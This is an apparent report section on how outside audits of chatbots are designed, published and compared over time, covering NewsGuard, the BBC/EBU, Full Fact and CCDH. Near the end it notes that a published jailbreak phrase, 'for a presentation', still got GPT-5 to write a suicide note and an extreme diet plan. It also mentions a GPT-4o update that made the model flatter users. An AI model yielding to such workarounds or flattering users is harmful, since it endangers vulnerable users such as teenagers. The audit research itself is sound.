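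All of this is true, but if it excuses every different result, no re-run could ever count against NewsGuard. The reply is also weaker for the March audit than for NewsGuard's monthly ones. It depends on NewsGuard testing claims in the month they are spreading, but the Pravda network had spread the claims in the March audit at various times between April 2022 and February 2025. Corrections to any older claims on the list could have appeared long before the first test.

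Some results would still count as failures. The 450 saved answers haven't changed, so if outside raters applied NewsGuard's rules to them and found a rate of 20%, the original figure would be in serious doubt. An auditor could also test the explanation about timing in a single day, by checking whether chatbots do worse on this month's false claims than on last year's. If they did equally badly on both, new corrections couldn't be why later tests find lower rates.

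An independent team could also pick 15 claims that are spreading now, write all three kinds of prompt, and test the same ten chatbots within the month. A rate of 5% would be a failed replication, but a rate of 25% wouldn't, because two sets of 15 claims can easily differ by that much through chance.

If NewsGuard is right that results can change within weeks, its 33% failure rate applies only to ten products as they were in early 2025. People still use it as a general fact. *TildeOpen LLM* (2026), a paper on a European language model, cites it to help justify extra filtering of Russian-language training data. Leaving out propaganda sites is probably sensible, but a year-old failure rate on prompts designed partly to provoke falsehoods adds little support for doing so.

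### Later tests with new prompts

Several groups have since asked roughly the same question with their own prompts. *Talking points* (Maristany de las Casas, 2025) reports ISD's test of four chatbots in five languages. *AI chatbots citing Russian propaganda sourced from EU-sanctioned outlet* (Nilsson-Julien, 2026) describes a test of five models by the British think tank Demos. The Global Disinformation Index tested two models for *Russia benefitting from Data Voids to influence LLMs* (2026).

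| Audit | Subject of the prompts | What counted | Rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| NewsGuard, March 2025 | 15 false claims spread by Pravda | Repeating the claim, even with a caveat | 33% |
| *LLMs grooming or data voids?*, April 2025 | Well-known and obscure Kremlin claims | Confirming the claim | 5% |
| Maristany de las Casas, October 2025 | The war in Ukraine, in neutral, biased and malicious questions | Citing a source tied to the Russian state | 18% |
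| Nilsson-Julien, July 2026 | 50 lurid claims from a fake human rights group | Endorsing the claim or treating it as legitimate | 16.6% |
| GDI, October 2026 | Topics with little or no mainstream coverage | Repeating a false or contested claim | about 70% |

These figures don't contradict one another, because no two of the audits measured the same thing. ISD's rate can include accurate answers, since a chatbot can cite a Russian ministry and then correct the ministry's claim. GDI picked topics on which it had already found a data void, so its 70% shows how badly chatbots can do when good sources are missing, but not how often users run into such topics.

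ISD's test is the most useful for the argument about Pravda. Only two links in its 300 answers led to the Pravda network, although almost a fifth of the answers cited a source tied to the Russian state. Maristany de las Casas nevertheless says that outsiders have too little data to tell whether grooming is happening on a large scale.

The largest attempt to settle how often chatbots repeat Kremlin propaganda appeared in December 2026. In *Are Chatbots Spreading Propaganda?*, Greene and Shapiro (2026) describe their study in the Proceedings of the National Academy of Sciences, which used an automated system to audit leading chatbots. They found that chatbots repeat and cite Kremlin propaganda much less often than earlier work suggested, even when asked about stories the Kremlin is pushing. When chatbots did give the Kremlin's view, they questioned it more than half the time.

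### How much to publish

Full publication would have prevented much of this dispute, but it carries risks. A company that has the prompts can train its model on them or write a filter for them, and its score will improve even if its chatbot handles similar questions as badly as before. The score can also improve by accident, when the chatbot's web search finds the published audit with the right answers in it. Some materials can also help people do harm, such as a list of prompts that get past a chatbot's safeguards.

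Auditors have four main options:

| Policy | What outsiders can do | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|
| Full release | All three checks, at once | Companies can train on the prompts |
| Release on request | Whatever the auditor agrees to | The auditor can turn critics away |
| Delayed release | Re-score the answers later, or re-run the prompts on newer versions | Nobody can check the figure while it is news |
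| Private reserve | Check the published part | Outsiders have to trust the auditor about the rest |

Alyukov and his colleagues released their materials in full through Harvard's public data archive. ISD printed all 15 of its English questions. NewsGuard releases material on request, but says it has given researchers "fresher" false claims and prompts. Researchers can use those to run a new test, but not to re-score or re-run the old one. This may explain why NewsGuard describes itself as open to verification while Al Jazeera's contributors complained that it had refused to share its prompts with journalists.

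Delayed release would suit NewsGuard. It says its audits measure how chatbots handle a claim while the claim is spreading, so there is little reason to keep old prompts secret. It could publish each month's prompts, answers and codes three months later. To show that it hadn't altered the file in the meantime, it could publish a hash of the file at the start of the delay. A hash is a short string of characters computed from a file, and changing even one letter of the file produces a different string.

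Keeping some prompts private is better for questions that stay useful for years, such as those about medicines or voting rules. The auditor publishes a randomly chosen half of the prompts and keeps the rest private. Suppose a chatbot called Alder fails on 40% of both halves in March, but in September it fails on 10% of the published prompts and 35% of the private ones. Most of the improvement is specific to the published prompts, and Alder is only slightly better in general.

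For harmful subjects, auditors can publish the codes and a description of each answer, and give the full text only to researchers who agree to keep it secure. Those researchers can still re-score the answers themselves.

### A checklist from medicine

Medical researchers already have an agreed list of what to report. Huo, Collins and colleagues (2025), in *Reporting guideline for Chatbot Health Advice studies*, introduced the Chatbot Assessment Reporting Tool, or CHART. They reviewed 137 studies of chatbots' health advice and found that fewer than 40% reported basics such as the date of the test or the number of prompts. They then surveyed 531 people, including doctors, editors and patients, and a panel of 48 agreed on a final list of 12 items, divided into 39 smaller ones.

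*What do AI chatbots do after users decline therapeutic redirection* (Nepal, Heo and colleagues, 2026) audits how chatbots respond when a user mentions suicidal thoughts and then turns down outside help. The audit follows CHART, and the table shows how it deals with each item.

| CHART item | What to report | Nepal and colleagues |
|---|---|---|
| 1. Title and abstract | That the study tests chatbots on health | A title that says so and a structured abstract |
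| 2. Background | Reasons for the study and its questions | Three questions about referrals to outside help |
| 3. Model identifiers | Names, versions, release dates, open or closed | 17 chatbots from eight companies, with versions in a supplement |
| 4. Model details | Whether anyone has modified the model | Default behaviour, with no hidden instructions |
| 5. Prompts | The prompts, their sources and who wrote them | 15 opening messages that clinicians adapted from a standard risk scale |
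| 6. Queries | Route, dates, places, separate chats and all answers | API access through OpenRouter in September 2026, with 2,550 conversations |
| 7. Evaluation | The standard for a good answer, who judged it, and blinding | Two language models as judges, and one person who coded 100 replies |
| 8. Sample size | How the researchers decided on it | Ten runs of each opening message on each chatbot |
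| 9. Analysis | Statistical methods, including for repeats | Intervals, regressions and tests of newer against older versions |
| 10. Results | Performance, types of error and harmful answers | Every chatbot recommended help at first, then kept doing so through an average of 0.01 to 9.94 of ten refusals |
| 11. Discussion | Context, limitations and implications | A warning that apps may behave differently |
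| 12. Open science | Conflicts, funding, ethics, protocol and data | No conflicts or funding reported, and a data statement in a supplement |

CHART covers all three kinds of check. Items 6 and 7 give other researchers what they need for re-scoring, items 3 to 6 let them re-run the prompts, and item 5 helps them write new ones.

But a study can report everything and still have weaknesses, and Huo and colleagues say that CHART doesn't appraise quality. Nepal and colleagues found that all five newer chatbot versions they tested stopped recommending outside help sooner than their predecessors. Their significance tests apparently treat each chatbot's 150 conversations as independent, although these began with only 15 different opening messages. CHART covers whether researchers describe their statistics, but not whether they chose the right ones.

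A version for journalists could drop the items on ethics approval, patient data and modified models, which rarely apply to a newspaper's test of ChatGPT. It would need some items that CHART's checklist doesn't spell out:

- what the headline percentage is a share of, and which answers the auditor left out
- the type of account, its registered age, and whether search and memory were on
- the date on which the "correct" answers were correct
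- whether the auditor sells to, campaigns against or is suing any company in the test
- where the saved answers are, and when outsiders can see them

It would also have to be short. A newsroom on a deadline won't fill in 39 boxes, but it could fill in one page, and its editors would find most of that page useful before publication.

### Plans made in advance

Item 12 of CHART is for the protocol, or study plan. The plan is most valuable if the auditor preregisters it by putting a dated copy in a public archive before collecting any answers. Readers can then see whether the auditor changed the coding scheme, dropped a chatbot or switched to a more striking headline figure after seeing the results. CHART doesn't require preregistration, and one completed form, *Appendix A. CHART Checklist and Methodological Diagram*, lists the protocol as "N/A".

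An auditor who tests chatbots on breaking news can't list the prompts months ahead, but can preregister the rule for choosing them. For example, NewsGuard could commit to testing the ten most widely shared false claims in its catalogue on the first of each month, and say in advance how it will count refusals. It could still report unplanned findings if it labelled them as such.

Preregistration also lets readers see which audits were planned but never published. Suppose many groups each test a chatbot on 30 prompts, and its true failure rate is 20%. About one group in eight will find a rate of 30% or more by chance. If only those groups publish, or only they get news coverage, the average reported rate will be about 33%, even though every group worked honestly.

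This helps explain Greene and Shapiro's odd claim that earlier audits overstated the problem mainly because they were too small. A small audit's estimate is imprecise, but it is no more likely to be too high than too low. Small audits become misleading when people hear only about the alarming results. With 300 prompts per group, almost no audits would reach 30% by luck, so there would be far fewer false alarms to report.

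But selective publication probably doesn't explain NewsGuard's 33%. NewsGuard was publishing results every month then, including better ones, and its March figure for general news was almost the same.

### Auditors' interests

Some auditors gain from a high failure rate. It helps broadcasters in dispute with AI companies over their journalism, and it gives campaign groups such as CCDH a stronger case for regulation.

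NewsGuard's interest is more direct, because it sells AI companies a remedy for the problem it measures. In her article about the audits, Sadeghi also promotes FAILSafe, a NewsGuard product that supplies AI companies with data on false claims. The menu on NewsGuard's *The Who and How of Ten Years of Russian Disinformation* still listed it in August 2026. A high failure rate helps to sell such a product, but a company that hopes to sell to OpenAI or Google also has a reason not to embarrass them. NewsGuard said it withheld individual scores because the problem affected the whole industry. That may be true, but the policy also suited its business. In May 2025 it offered the version of the audit that named the chatbots only to people who worked at AI companies.

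Sadeghi has since moved to Alethea, a firm that sells software for detecting disinformation campaigns. *How disinformation reaches AI chatbots* (Sadeghi, June 2026) repeated the one-in-three figure without mentioning any of the later tests. She wrote that three independent investigations had made the finding credible. But by her own description, only NewsGuard's investigation tested chatbots. The other two, by the American Sunlight Project and the French agency VIGINUM, documented the network of websites. They are good evidence that Pravda exists and publishes on a huge scale, but they don't show how often chatbots repeat its claims.

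The critics have interests too, though smaller ones. Alyukov and his colleagues declared no competing interests, but academics get attention for contradicting a famous figure. Greene and Shapiro, who argue that manual audits are inadequate, built an automated auditing system.

Involving someone who would prefer a different answer is a better safeguard than disclosing such interests. NewsGuard and its critics could agree on the prompts and coding scheme, each write down which result would change their minds, and then run the 580-answer comparison together.

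## Recording versions and comparing results over time

A company can replace the model behind a chatbot without changing the chatbot's name. When the EBU's broadcasters tested the free version of ChatGPT in May and June 2025, it ran on GPT-4o by default. By 16 October, around the time the study came out, the default was a basic version of GPT-5. Anyone who read the results and then tried a question in the free version was using a different model from the one the journalists had tested.

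A model can change while its name stays the same. In April 2025 OpenAI updated the GPT-4o model that ran in ChatGPT, then withdrew the update within days because it had made the model flatter its users. An auditor who tested the app before, during and after would have recorded "GPT-4o" each time. OpenAI announced that update, but companies also make smaller updates without announcing them.

One name can cover several models at once, because a chatbot may route questions to different models and paying subscribers often get a different default. Companies also rename their products. KFF, an American health policy organization, put the same 11 false health claims to three chatbots in November 2023, March 2024 and August 2024. By the last round, Google had renamed Bard to Gemini and Microsoft had renamed Bing Chat to Copilot.

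Testers who use an API have an easier time, because companies often offer dated versions of a model there. These versions made possible the best-known early study of drift, meaning change in a chatbot's behaviour over time. In *How Is ChatGPT's Behavior Changing over Time?* (2023), Lingjiao Chen, Matei Zaharia and James Zou reported that GPT-4's accuracy at recognizing prime numbers fell from 98% in March 2023 to 2% in June. The computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor pointed out that every number in the test was prime, so a model that had merely switched its default answer from "yes" to "no" would show the same fall. After adding numbers that weren't prime, Chen and his colleagues reported a smaller fall, from 84% to 51%.

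NewsGuard's tests are one-sided in the same way, because every claim in them is false. A chatbot that became more likely to reject any claim would score better, even if it also began to reject true ones. Adding a few surprising but true claims to each round would show whether this had happened.

### What to write down

Auditors can't see which model answered, so they have to record everything they can observe. The table lists what a version record should include and why.

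| Item | Why it matters |
|---|---|
| Product and route | An API test may not match the app |
| Model name as displayed, or "none shown" | Some products offer no choice of model and don't name the one in use |
| Subscription tier | Free and paid users may get different models |
| Settings, such as search, memory and registered age | Defaults change, and each can alter the answer |
| Place and language | The chatbot may find different sources |
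| Date and time, with time zone | A correction may appear online within hours |
| Prompt and full answer | An excerpt can leave out a caveat or an error |
| Sources, and where each one appears in the answer | Other raters need to know which claim each link is meant to support |
| Screenshot or share link | The saved text doesn't show what the user saw on the page |

Recording the full answer matters because chatbots sometimes put caveats near the end. In NPR's test, Meta AI presented a false story about Ukrainian soldiers in France as something a French magazine had reported. It didn't mention until the sixth paragraph that it couldn't find official confirmation, so a rater who had only the first five would have missed that caveat.

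A share link is a web address where the company displays a copy of the conversation. It is harder to fake than a screenshot, but the company or the account holder can remove it, so auditors should keep both. They should also save copies of the pages the chatbot cites, since those may change.

The record should include the prompts that produced no response. Google's AI summaries appeared for 27 of NPR's 30 queries, while Bing's appeared for fewer than half. If Bing showed summaries for different queries next year, its failure rate could change without the summaries getting better or worse.

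Full Fact's trial of false claims, which began in February 2026, shows how recording model versions can help in a dispute. Google objected that the charity had used "out-of-date Gemini models". But Full Fact had recorded which of three Gemini models gave each wrong answer, and its list includes seven claims that Gemini 3.1 Pro got wrong. That model belonged to what Full Fact called Google's most recent generation, so age can't explain all the errors. Readers can't make the same check for ChatGPT or Grok, because Full Fact used "ChatGPT 5" and "Grok 4" without specifying a particular model. Google also told CNN and CCDH that they had tested an older model, an objection that an auditor can assess only if the version was recorded.

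### Two records compared

The EBU published a table of the versions it tested, along with the defaults that applied just before publication. NewsGuard uses shorter labels for versions in two public summaries, *Quarterly AI False Claim Monitor — January 2026* and *Quarterly AI False Claim Monitor — May 2026*.

| Chatbot | EBU, May and June 2025 | EBU, defaults on 16 October 2025 | NewsGuard, January and May 2026 |
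|---|---|---|---|
| ChatGPT | Free, GPT-4o | GPT-5 basic | ChatGPT-5.2 |
| Copilot | Free, no model options | Quick Response | Copilot |
| Gemini | Free, 2.5 Flash | 2.5 Flash | Gemini |
| Perplexity | Free, no model options | Default search | Perplexity's answer engine |

The EBU's record is better because it gives the tier for all four products and a model name for two. For Copilot and Perplexity, even a careful tester could record only that the product offered no choice of model, so nobody outside the two companies can tell whether the model has changed since.

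NewsGuard's summaries name 11 chatbots but give a version number only for ChatGPT, and they don't list tiers for any of them. Both rounds, four months apart, use the label "ChatGPT-5.2", but the product may have changed between them. NewsGuard's older labels are even vaguer. Its *August 2024 -- AI Misinformation Monitor of Leading AI Chatbots* (2024) lists "ChatGPT-4", when OpenAI offered GPT-4, GPT-4o and GPT-4o mini.

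If a company doesn't disclose its updates, auditors can look for them by asking a small set of fixed questions several times at the start of an audit and again at the end. If the answers differ sharply, the results may come from two versions, and the auditors should report the two periods separately.

### NewsGuard's rising rate

NewsGuard has tested chatbots on false claims in the news since July 2024, using new claims in each round. Its most quoted finding is that the share of answers repeating a false claim rose from 18% in August 2024 to 35% in August 2025.

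The rate didn't rise steadily in the months in between. Sadeghi and colleagues reported a rate of 30% in the first round. It fell to 18% and then began to climb. NewsGuard's *November 2024 -- AI Misinformation Monitor of Leading AI Chatbots* (2024) found no improvement on the October 2024 edition (2024), and the December 2024 edition (2025) reported a "strong decline in performance".

| Round | Chatbots | Repeated a false claim | Non-response | Debunked it |
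|---|---|---|---|---|
| July 2024 | 10 | 30% | 29% | 41% |
| August 2024 | 10 | 18% | 31% | 51% |
| September 2024 | 10 | 18% | 20% | 62% |
| October 2024 | 10 | 25% | 22% | 54% |
| November 2024 | 10 | 27% | 18% | 56% |
| December 2024 | 10 | 40% | 22% | 38% |
| March 2025 | 11 | 31% | 11% | 58% |
| April 2025 | 11 | 28% | 13% | 58% |
| June 2025 | 11 | 28% | 12% | 60% |
| July 2025 | 11 | 20% | 5% | 75% |
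| August 2025 | 10 | 35% | 0% | 65% |

The table covers 11 of the first 14 months. In two of the other three, NewsGuard ran a different kind of test. *January 2025 — AI Misinformation Monitor of Leading AI Chatbots Multilingual Edition* (2025) covered seven languages, and in the May 2025 round NewsGuard reported on claims from the Pravda network.

August 2024 tied with September for the lowest rate in the table. Comparing July 2024 with July 2025 would have shown a fall from 30% to 20%, and comparing December 2024 with July 2025 would have shown the rate halving. Comparing August with August was natural for an anniversary report, so there is no reason to suspect that NewsGuard picked the months for effect. But the rate varies so much from month to month that comparing any two months is a poor way to judge the trend. Of the 55 possible pairs in the table, five differ by 17 points or more.

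A better method is to fit a straight line to all eleven rates. The line rises by about 5 points over the 13 months, with a 95% interval from −9 to +20 points. NewsGuard's data are therefore compatible with a large rise in false claims, no change, or a moderate fall.

### What happened when chatbots stopped refusing

Between the two Augusts, the share of questions the chatbots didn't answer fell from 31% to 0%. The "fail rate" counts these non-responses, so it fell too, from 49% to 35%. Among only the questions the chatbots answered, the share of answers with false claims rose from 26% (18 out of 69) to 35%, about half the rise in the headline.

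NewsGuard explains the change as a trade-off in which chatbots gained web search and answered more often, which gave them more chances to repeat false claims. This must be part of the explanation, because a chatbot that refuses to answer can't repeat a false claim. But the share of answers that debunked the claim also rose, from 51% to 65%, which NewsGuard doesn't mention in its announcement.

Trend lines fitted to all eleven rounds give a more favourable picture than comparing the two Augusts. Over the period, non-responses fell by about 25 points, debunks rose by about 20 (interval 4 to 36), and false claims rose by only about 5. The best-supported trend in the first year is therefore that chatbots corrected false claims more often, mainly because they refused less. This calculation treats the months as independent and can't correct for any steady change in how hard the claims were.

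Monthly results probably vary largely because some claims are harder than others, as NewsGuard has often said. *September 2024 -- AI Misinformation Monitor of Leading AI Chatbots* (NewsGuard, 2024) attributed a better result to false claims that were unusually prominent and widely debunked. In June 2025 the company blamed a bad month on a surge of breaking news, including the war between Israel and Iran. *July 2025 — AI False Claim Monitor* (NewsGuard, 2025) then suggested that results might have improved the next month because it was quieter. NewsGuard should have applied the same caution to its yearly comparison.

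Models can be updated without any change in the overall fail rate. NewsGuard's *April 2025 — AI Misinformation Monitor of Leading AI Chatbots* (2025) lists major releases by OpenAI, Google and Anthropic that month, yet the fail rate stayed at 41.51%, the same as in March. False claims fell slightly, but non-responses, which also count as fails, rose by the same amount.

### From monthly to quarterly

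NewsGuard's rate fell from 35% in August 2025 to just over 28% in January 2026. A typical month in the table differs from the average by about 7 points, so a drop of that size is little evidence of improvement. The public summary of the May 2026 round gives no rate.

NewsGuard also changed the group of chatbots, testing ten in August 2025 and the same ten plus DeepSeek in January 2026. The addition probably had little effect on the average. If the original ten failed 28% of the time, an eleventh that failed 60% of the time would raise the average to 31%. NewsGuard could remove this doubt by publishing the average for the ten chatbots tested in both rounds.

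The move from monthly to quarterly rounds matters more. If rates keep varying as much as they did in the first year, the difference between two yearly averages has a margin of error of about 6 points with twelve rounds a year and about 10 points with four. NewsGuard could make up for this by testing 30 claims per quarter instead of 10, since a larger set would be less likely to be unusually easy or hard.

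The 24% figure from NewsGuard's July 2026 audit of pro-China claims can't be compared with the earlier figures because, unlike them, it excludes malign prompts.

### The BBC's two rounds

The BBC tested four chatbots in December 2024 and tested the same four again as part of the EBU's study. According to Press Gazette, it asked 100 questions about the news in the first round, and in both rounds it told the chatbots to use BBC sources where possible. The EBU compared the BBC's results from the two rounds and left out those of the other broadcasters.

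| | December 2024 | May and June 2025 |
|---|---|---|
| Answers rated | 362 | 237 |
| ChatGPT | Enterprise, GPT-4o | Free, GPT-4o |
| Copilot | Pro, model not specified | Free, no model options |
| Gemini | Standard, model not specified | Free, 2.5 Flash |
| Perplexity | Pro, default model | Free, no model options |
| Any significant issue | 51% | 37% |
| Accuracy | 31% | 25% |
| Context | 22% | 13% |
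| Opinion and fact | 12% | 3% |
| Refusals | 13 | 1 |

If the answers were independent, the interval for the 14-point fall would be 6 to 22 points. The true interval is somewhat wider because four chatbots answered each question, but chance alone is still an unlikely explanation for the fall. The 6-point improvement in accuracy could easily be due to chance.

The questions changed in a way that probably made the second round easier. With 22 broadcasters to coordinate, the organizers had to settle the shared questions further in advance, so they included fewer stories that were still developing. The EBU acknowledges this and says chatbots are known to struggle with such stories. The effect could be large. In the full study, 47% of answers about the death toll of the Myanmar earthquake had significant issues other than sourcing, compared with 14% of answers about where Elon Musk comes from.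 If the share of questions like the Myanmar one fell from 40% to 10% between rounds, and the rest were like the Musk one, the failure rate would drop by about 10 points with no change in the chatbots.

The change of tier probably had the opposite effect. The BBC mostly used business or paid versions in the first round and free ones in the second. If paid versions give better answers, the improvement for someone who stayed on the same tier was larger than the figures show. The two effects may partly cancel out, but nobody measured either.

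The scoring may have changed as well. Press Gazette lists impartiality and the representation of BBC content among the first round's criteria, and neither was a separate criterion in the second. The EBU says it compared only measures that were similar in both rounds, but it also says the definitions of key statistics differed slightly. If the 51% includes problems that raters no longer looked for in 2025, part of the fall comes from using fewer criteria.

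Some of the more specific findings are stronger. The number of BBC answers without a direct link fell from 25 to one. That drop is too large to be chance, and checking for links requires little judgement. Gemini's failures on context fell from 36% to 5%, while Copilot's stayed around 24%. The questions and criteria changed in the same way for both chatbots, so easier questions can't fully explain Gemini's improvement. A new model is the most likely cause, but the first record doesn't include the name of the Gemini model the BBC tested.

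The EBU itself warns against comparing the BBC's original 51% with the 45% for all the broadcasters together.

### The same questions every day

Most repeated audits leave gaps of weeks or months, so auditors can't tell a lasting change from an unlucky day. Full Fact's benchmark, which it first reported on in the autumn of 2026, has much shorter gaps. The charity's staff scored ten weeks of daily answers to 22 questions on five criteria:

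- factuality
- transparency about sources and uncertainty
- timeliness
- consistency
- civic responsibility, which includes balance on questions that matter to democracy

Full Fact counts a chatbot as consistent if it gives "materially the same answer" over time and when someone asks the question differently. It found clear failures in "a handful of cases", including one in which a chatbot stopped giving a coherent answer. It also found that chatbots were inconsistent in how openly they attributed claims to sources.

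Many answers were accurate, and no chatbot repeated the central falsehood behind any of the more sensitive civic questions. But chatbots sometimes presented old policies or figures as current, and several described rules from one part of the UK as if they applied across the UK. A chatbot can make the same mistake every day and still be consistent, so consistency is valuable only when the answers are also right.

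Daily testing can show when an answer changed, which an overall error rate hides. Suppose Alder, the imaginary chatbot, gets a question wrong on 35 of 70 days, an error rate of 50%. If the errors are scattered, the cause is probably random word choice or shifting search results, and a user who asks twice may get two different answers. If the first 35 answers are wrong and the rest are right, something changed on day 36. The auditor can then check whether the company announced an update or a new source appeared that day.

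Over ten weeks, each chatbot would produce about 1,540 answers, but to only 22 questions, so the answers would be weak evidence of how consistently it responds to questions about British public life in general.

### Fixed or fresh questions

Full Fact keeps its questions fixed, while NewsGuard writes new prompts for every round. With fixed questions, a change in the results can't come from the questions getting harder or easier, at least at first.

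The correct answers to fixed questions can change. The answer to "Who is the Pope?" changed in May 2025, and an auditor who didn't update the scoring would have marked correct answers as wrong. The question also became harder, because chatbots had to account for a recent change instead of giving a name that had been correct for 12 years.

Companies can also fix the answers to the specific questions an audit used. After NPR shared its failed queries with Microsoft, Bing stopped showing AI summaries for them. Google said it had already updated some of its responses. If NPR repeated the test with the same queries, Bing would appear to have solved the problem, even if its summaries of similar stories were as bad as before.

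Web search can produce the same effect without any action by the company. In Full Fact's trial, reporters asked about each claim shortly before publishing their fact check and again afterwards. Every chatbot that had first identified a fake picture of a Ryanair window as real gave the correct answer the second time. Chatbots often cited Full Fact's articles when their answers changed. But two Gemini models still identified a fake image of Earth, supposedly from the Artemis II mission, as real. Grok stopped presenting an invented quotation from Zohran Mamdani, the mayor of New York, as genuine, but its output then included the false claim that he was not the mayor.

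In *A benchmark for AI to build trust*, the charity Full Fact promises a public benchmark that outsiders can check, so chatbots may have access to its model answers before the next round of testing. Full Fact is right to publish these answers, but it should add unpublished questions before it claims that any chatbot has improved.

Fresh questions avoid these problems but vary in difficulty, and harder questions alone can make a chatbot seem worse. Suppose Alder fails on 5% of easy questions and 35% of hard ones. In March an auditor asks 60 easy questions and 40 hard ones, and the expected failure rate is 17%:

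0.6 × 5% + 0.4 × 35% = 17%

In September the news is more confusing, and the auditor's new list has 30 easy questions and 70 hard ones. Alder hasn't changed at all, but its expected failure rate is now 26%:

0.3 × 5% + 0.7 × 35% = 26%

The auditor would report that Alder's errors had risen by half. The results could hide a real improvement in the same way. If the company had released a better version, Alder 5, that failed on 4% of easy questions and 28% of hard ones, its September error rate would still be about 21%, higher than the old version's rate in March.

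### Linking one round to the next

The surest way to separate the two effects is to test both versions on both lists. Calling the old version Alder 4, the example gives these results:

| | March questions | September questions |
|---|---|---|
| Alder 4 | 17% | 26% |
| Alder 5 | 14% | 21% |

An auditor who tests only the current version in each round sees 17% and then 21%. The full table shows that the September questions were harder for both versions and that Alder 5 did better on both lists.

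For questions about the news, the September column is the more reliable comparison because the auditor can put new questions to both versions on the same day, when they can find the same web pages. In the March column, Alder 5 answers six months later than Alder 4 did. Corrections may have appeared online by then, so part of Alder 5's better score may come from newer web pages. Running both versions on the March questions in September would remove that advantage.

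Comparing an old version with a new one is possible only while the old one is still available. Companies often remove old models from their apps first and keep them in the API for longer. In that case, the auditor should test both versions through the API. If the old model were tested through the API and the new one through the app, the auditor couldn't tell whether a difference in results came from the model or from the app. An openly released model that the auditor has downloaded is always available and never changes. If it does worse on each new test list, the lists are probably getting harder. For news, this comparison is fair only if the model gets the same search results each time.

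When an old version of a chatbot is no longer available, auditors can still compare it with a newer one by repeating some of the earlier questions. International school tests such as PISA reuse unpublished questions from one round to the next to measure how much pupils' performance has changed, and add new questions to keep the test current. Auditors can also use the repeated questions to estimate how difficult each new question is, with the mixed models that NIST's statisticians recommend.

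An auditor needs a large shared core to detect small changes. If Alder's failure rate on the core falls from 20% to 15%, the auditor needs about 450 shared questions for an 80% chance of finding a significant difference, assuming a correlation of 0.5 between the two rounds. With a core of 30 questions, the auditor could detect only a very large change. If NewsGuard reused last quarter's claims, it would also have to allow for their age, because fact-checkers may have debunked them since.

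Keeping part of the core private helps, but the company can still see those questions because its servers receive every prompt. Auditors should therefore replace some private questions after each round, testing the old and new ones together at least once.

Overlap is just as useful when an auditor changes the method. In June 2025, the BBC could have put its second-round questions to the paid versions as well as the free ones. About 240 more answers would have shown how much the tier affected the results. When NewsGuard dropped malign prompts from its headline rate, it could have published that quarter's figure both with and without them, so readers could connect the new series to the old one.

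## How AI companies respond to outside findings

Companies usually answer an unflattering audit with a short statement to the press. Most of these statements make at least one of four claims, and each claim needs different evidence.

| The company's claim | Evidence that would support it | Who holds the evidence |
|---|---|---|
| The auditor tested an old version | The version that answered, and the new version's results on the same prompts | The company, though outsiders can test the new version |
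| The set-up was unrealistic | How often real users send such prompts or use such settings | Only the company |
| The raters scored the answers wrongly | The saved answers, the coding scheme and a second set of ratings | The auditor, and everyone else if the auditor publishes |
| The company has already fixed the problem | Results on new prompts of the same kind, before and after the repair | The company, or outsiders who tested before the repair |

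Google made two of these claims when CNN and CCDH reported that chatbots would help plan violent attacks. According to AFP's *‘Happy (and safe) shooting!’*, Google said the researchers had tested "an older model that no longer powers Gemini". It added that the current model had responded appropriately to "the vast majority of prompts" in an internal review, and had given no "actionable" information beyond what people can find in a library or online.

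Google's new model may be safer, but its review seems to have changed the scoring rule as well as the model. CCDH counted even publicly available maps as actionable. The old model might also have done well under Google's rule, so the review doesn't show that the new one is safer. To show that, Google would need to publish both models' results under the same rule, with numbers instead of "the vast majority". Even if the new model is much better, the audit still accurately describes the one people were using before.

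Gemma, a model Google releases for developers, allegedly invented a sexual assault accusation against the American senator Marsha Blackburn. Engadget's *Google removes AI model after it allegedly accused a senator* reports that Google said people were using the wrong product, because it had never meant Gemma to answer factual questions. The company removed Gemma from AI Studio, a website for trying out models, but kept it in the API. In a letter to Google, Blackburn objected that developers could still distribute the same model. She also pointed out that Gemini didn't invent any allegations when asked the same question. That supports Google's view that ordinary users wouldn't see this failure, but it also suggests that Google could have prevented it.

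Google and the Guardian disagreed about how to judge health answers in Google's AI Overviews. The newspaper's investigation found that summaries gave normal ranges for liver blood tests without allowing for a patient's age, sex or ethnicity. According to TechCrunch's *Google removes AI Overviews for certain medical queries*, Google said its clinicians had reviewed the queries and found that "in many instances, the information was not inaccurate". But the Guardian had objected to an omission, and a range that is correct for an average adult can still lead a particular patient to believe that an abnormal result is fine.

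Some companies don't address the findings. PBS's *Study says ChatGPT giving teens dangerous advice on drugs, alcohol and suicide* reports that OpenAI responded to *Fake Friend* with a general statement about improving how ChatGPT handles sensitive conversations. When Reuters asked xAI about its chatbot Grok in January 2026, the company repeatedly replied, "Legacy Media Lies".

### Twenty reports and one reply

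People who find a harmful answer can also report it to the company. CCDH's *OpenAI fails to respond to 19 out of 20 reports* describes a test of the web form OpenAI directs European Union users to. On 16 September 2025, researchers posing as Mimi, a 13-year-old from Dublin, held two conversations with ChatGPT, one about self-harm and suicide and one about eating disorders. The next day they submitted a separate report for each of the 20 most harmful answers. In the two weeks they monitored Mimi's email, OpenAI sent one reply, after seven days. It didn't say which report it was about or offer any next step.

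The 20 reports all came from one account on one day and concerned only two conversations, so OpenAI's staff or software may have treated them as duplicates and answered them together. The test is therefore closer to one observation than to 20, and it can't show how often OpenAI replies to other users. An interval of 1% to 24% for OpenAI's reply rate would be valid only if the reports were independent.

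The test shows that a child could report dangerous answers and get almost no response, which is a fair criticism. CCDH goes further in a heading, "OpenAI fails to act in the European Union", but the researchers measured emails, and a company can act on a report without replying. They could have tested for action by sending the same prompts again a month later. A larger test would use perhaps 50 accounts in several countries, each sending one report on a different day.

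Six weeks after CCDH published the phrase "for a presentation" in *Fake Friend*, researchers used it on a newer model, GPT-5, and still got a fictional suicide note and a five-day plan for a 500-calorie diet. CCDH doesn't say how many attempts failed, so these results don't give a failure rate, but OpenAI clearly hadn't blocked this published workaround.

### Patches and repairs

A patch stops a chatbot from failing on the prompts an auditor reported, while a general repair also stops it from failing on similar prompts the company hasn't seen. A few re-tests from 2026 help tell the two apart.

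Google removed its AI summaries for the exact liver-test questions that the Guardian had named. When the newspaper tried variants such as "lft reference range", the summaries still appeared, according to TechBriefly's *Google removes AI Overviews from medical queries* (2026). Hours after the Guardian published this, TechCrunch found that the variants no longer produced summaries either. Google had either extended the removals in response or already been doing so. TechSpot (2026) reports that other summaries the Guardian had criticized, on cancer and mental health, stayed up. Google defended these, saying they linked to reputable sources.

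Google removed the answer, as Microsoft did with the Bing summaries that failed NPR's test, so none of this shows that Google's AI got better at explaining blood tests. Removing a misleading medical answer may well be the safest thing to do, but people could still ask the same questions in AI Mode, Google's chatbot-style search, and a full re-test would include those answers.

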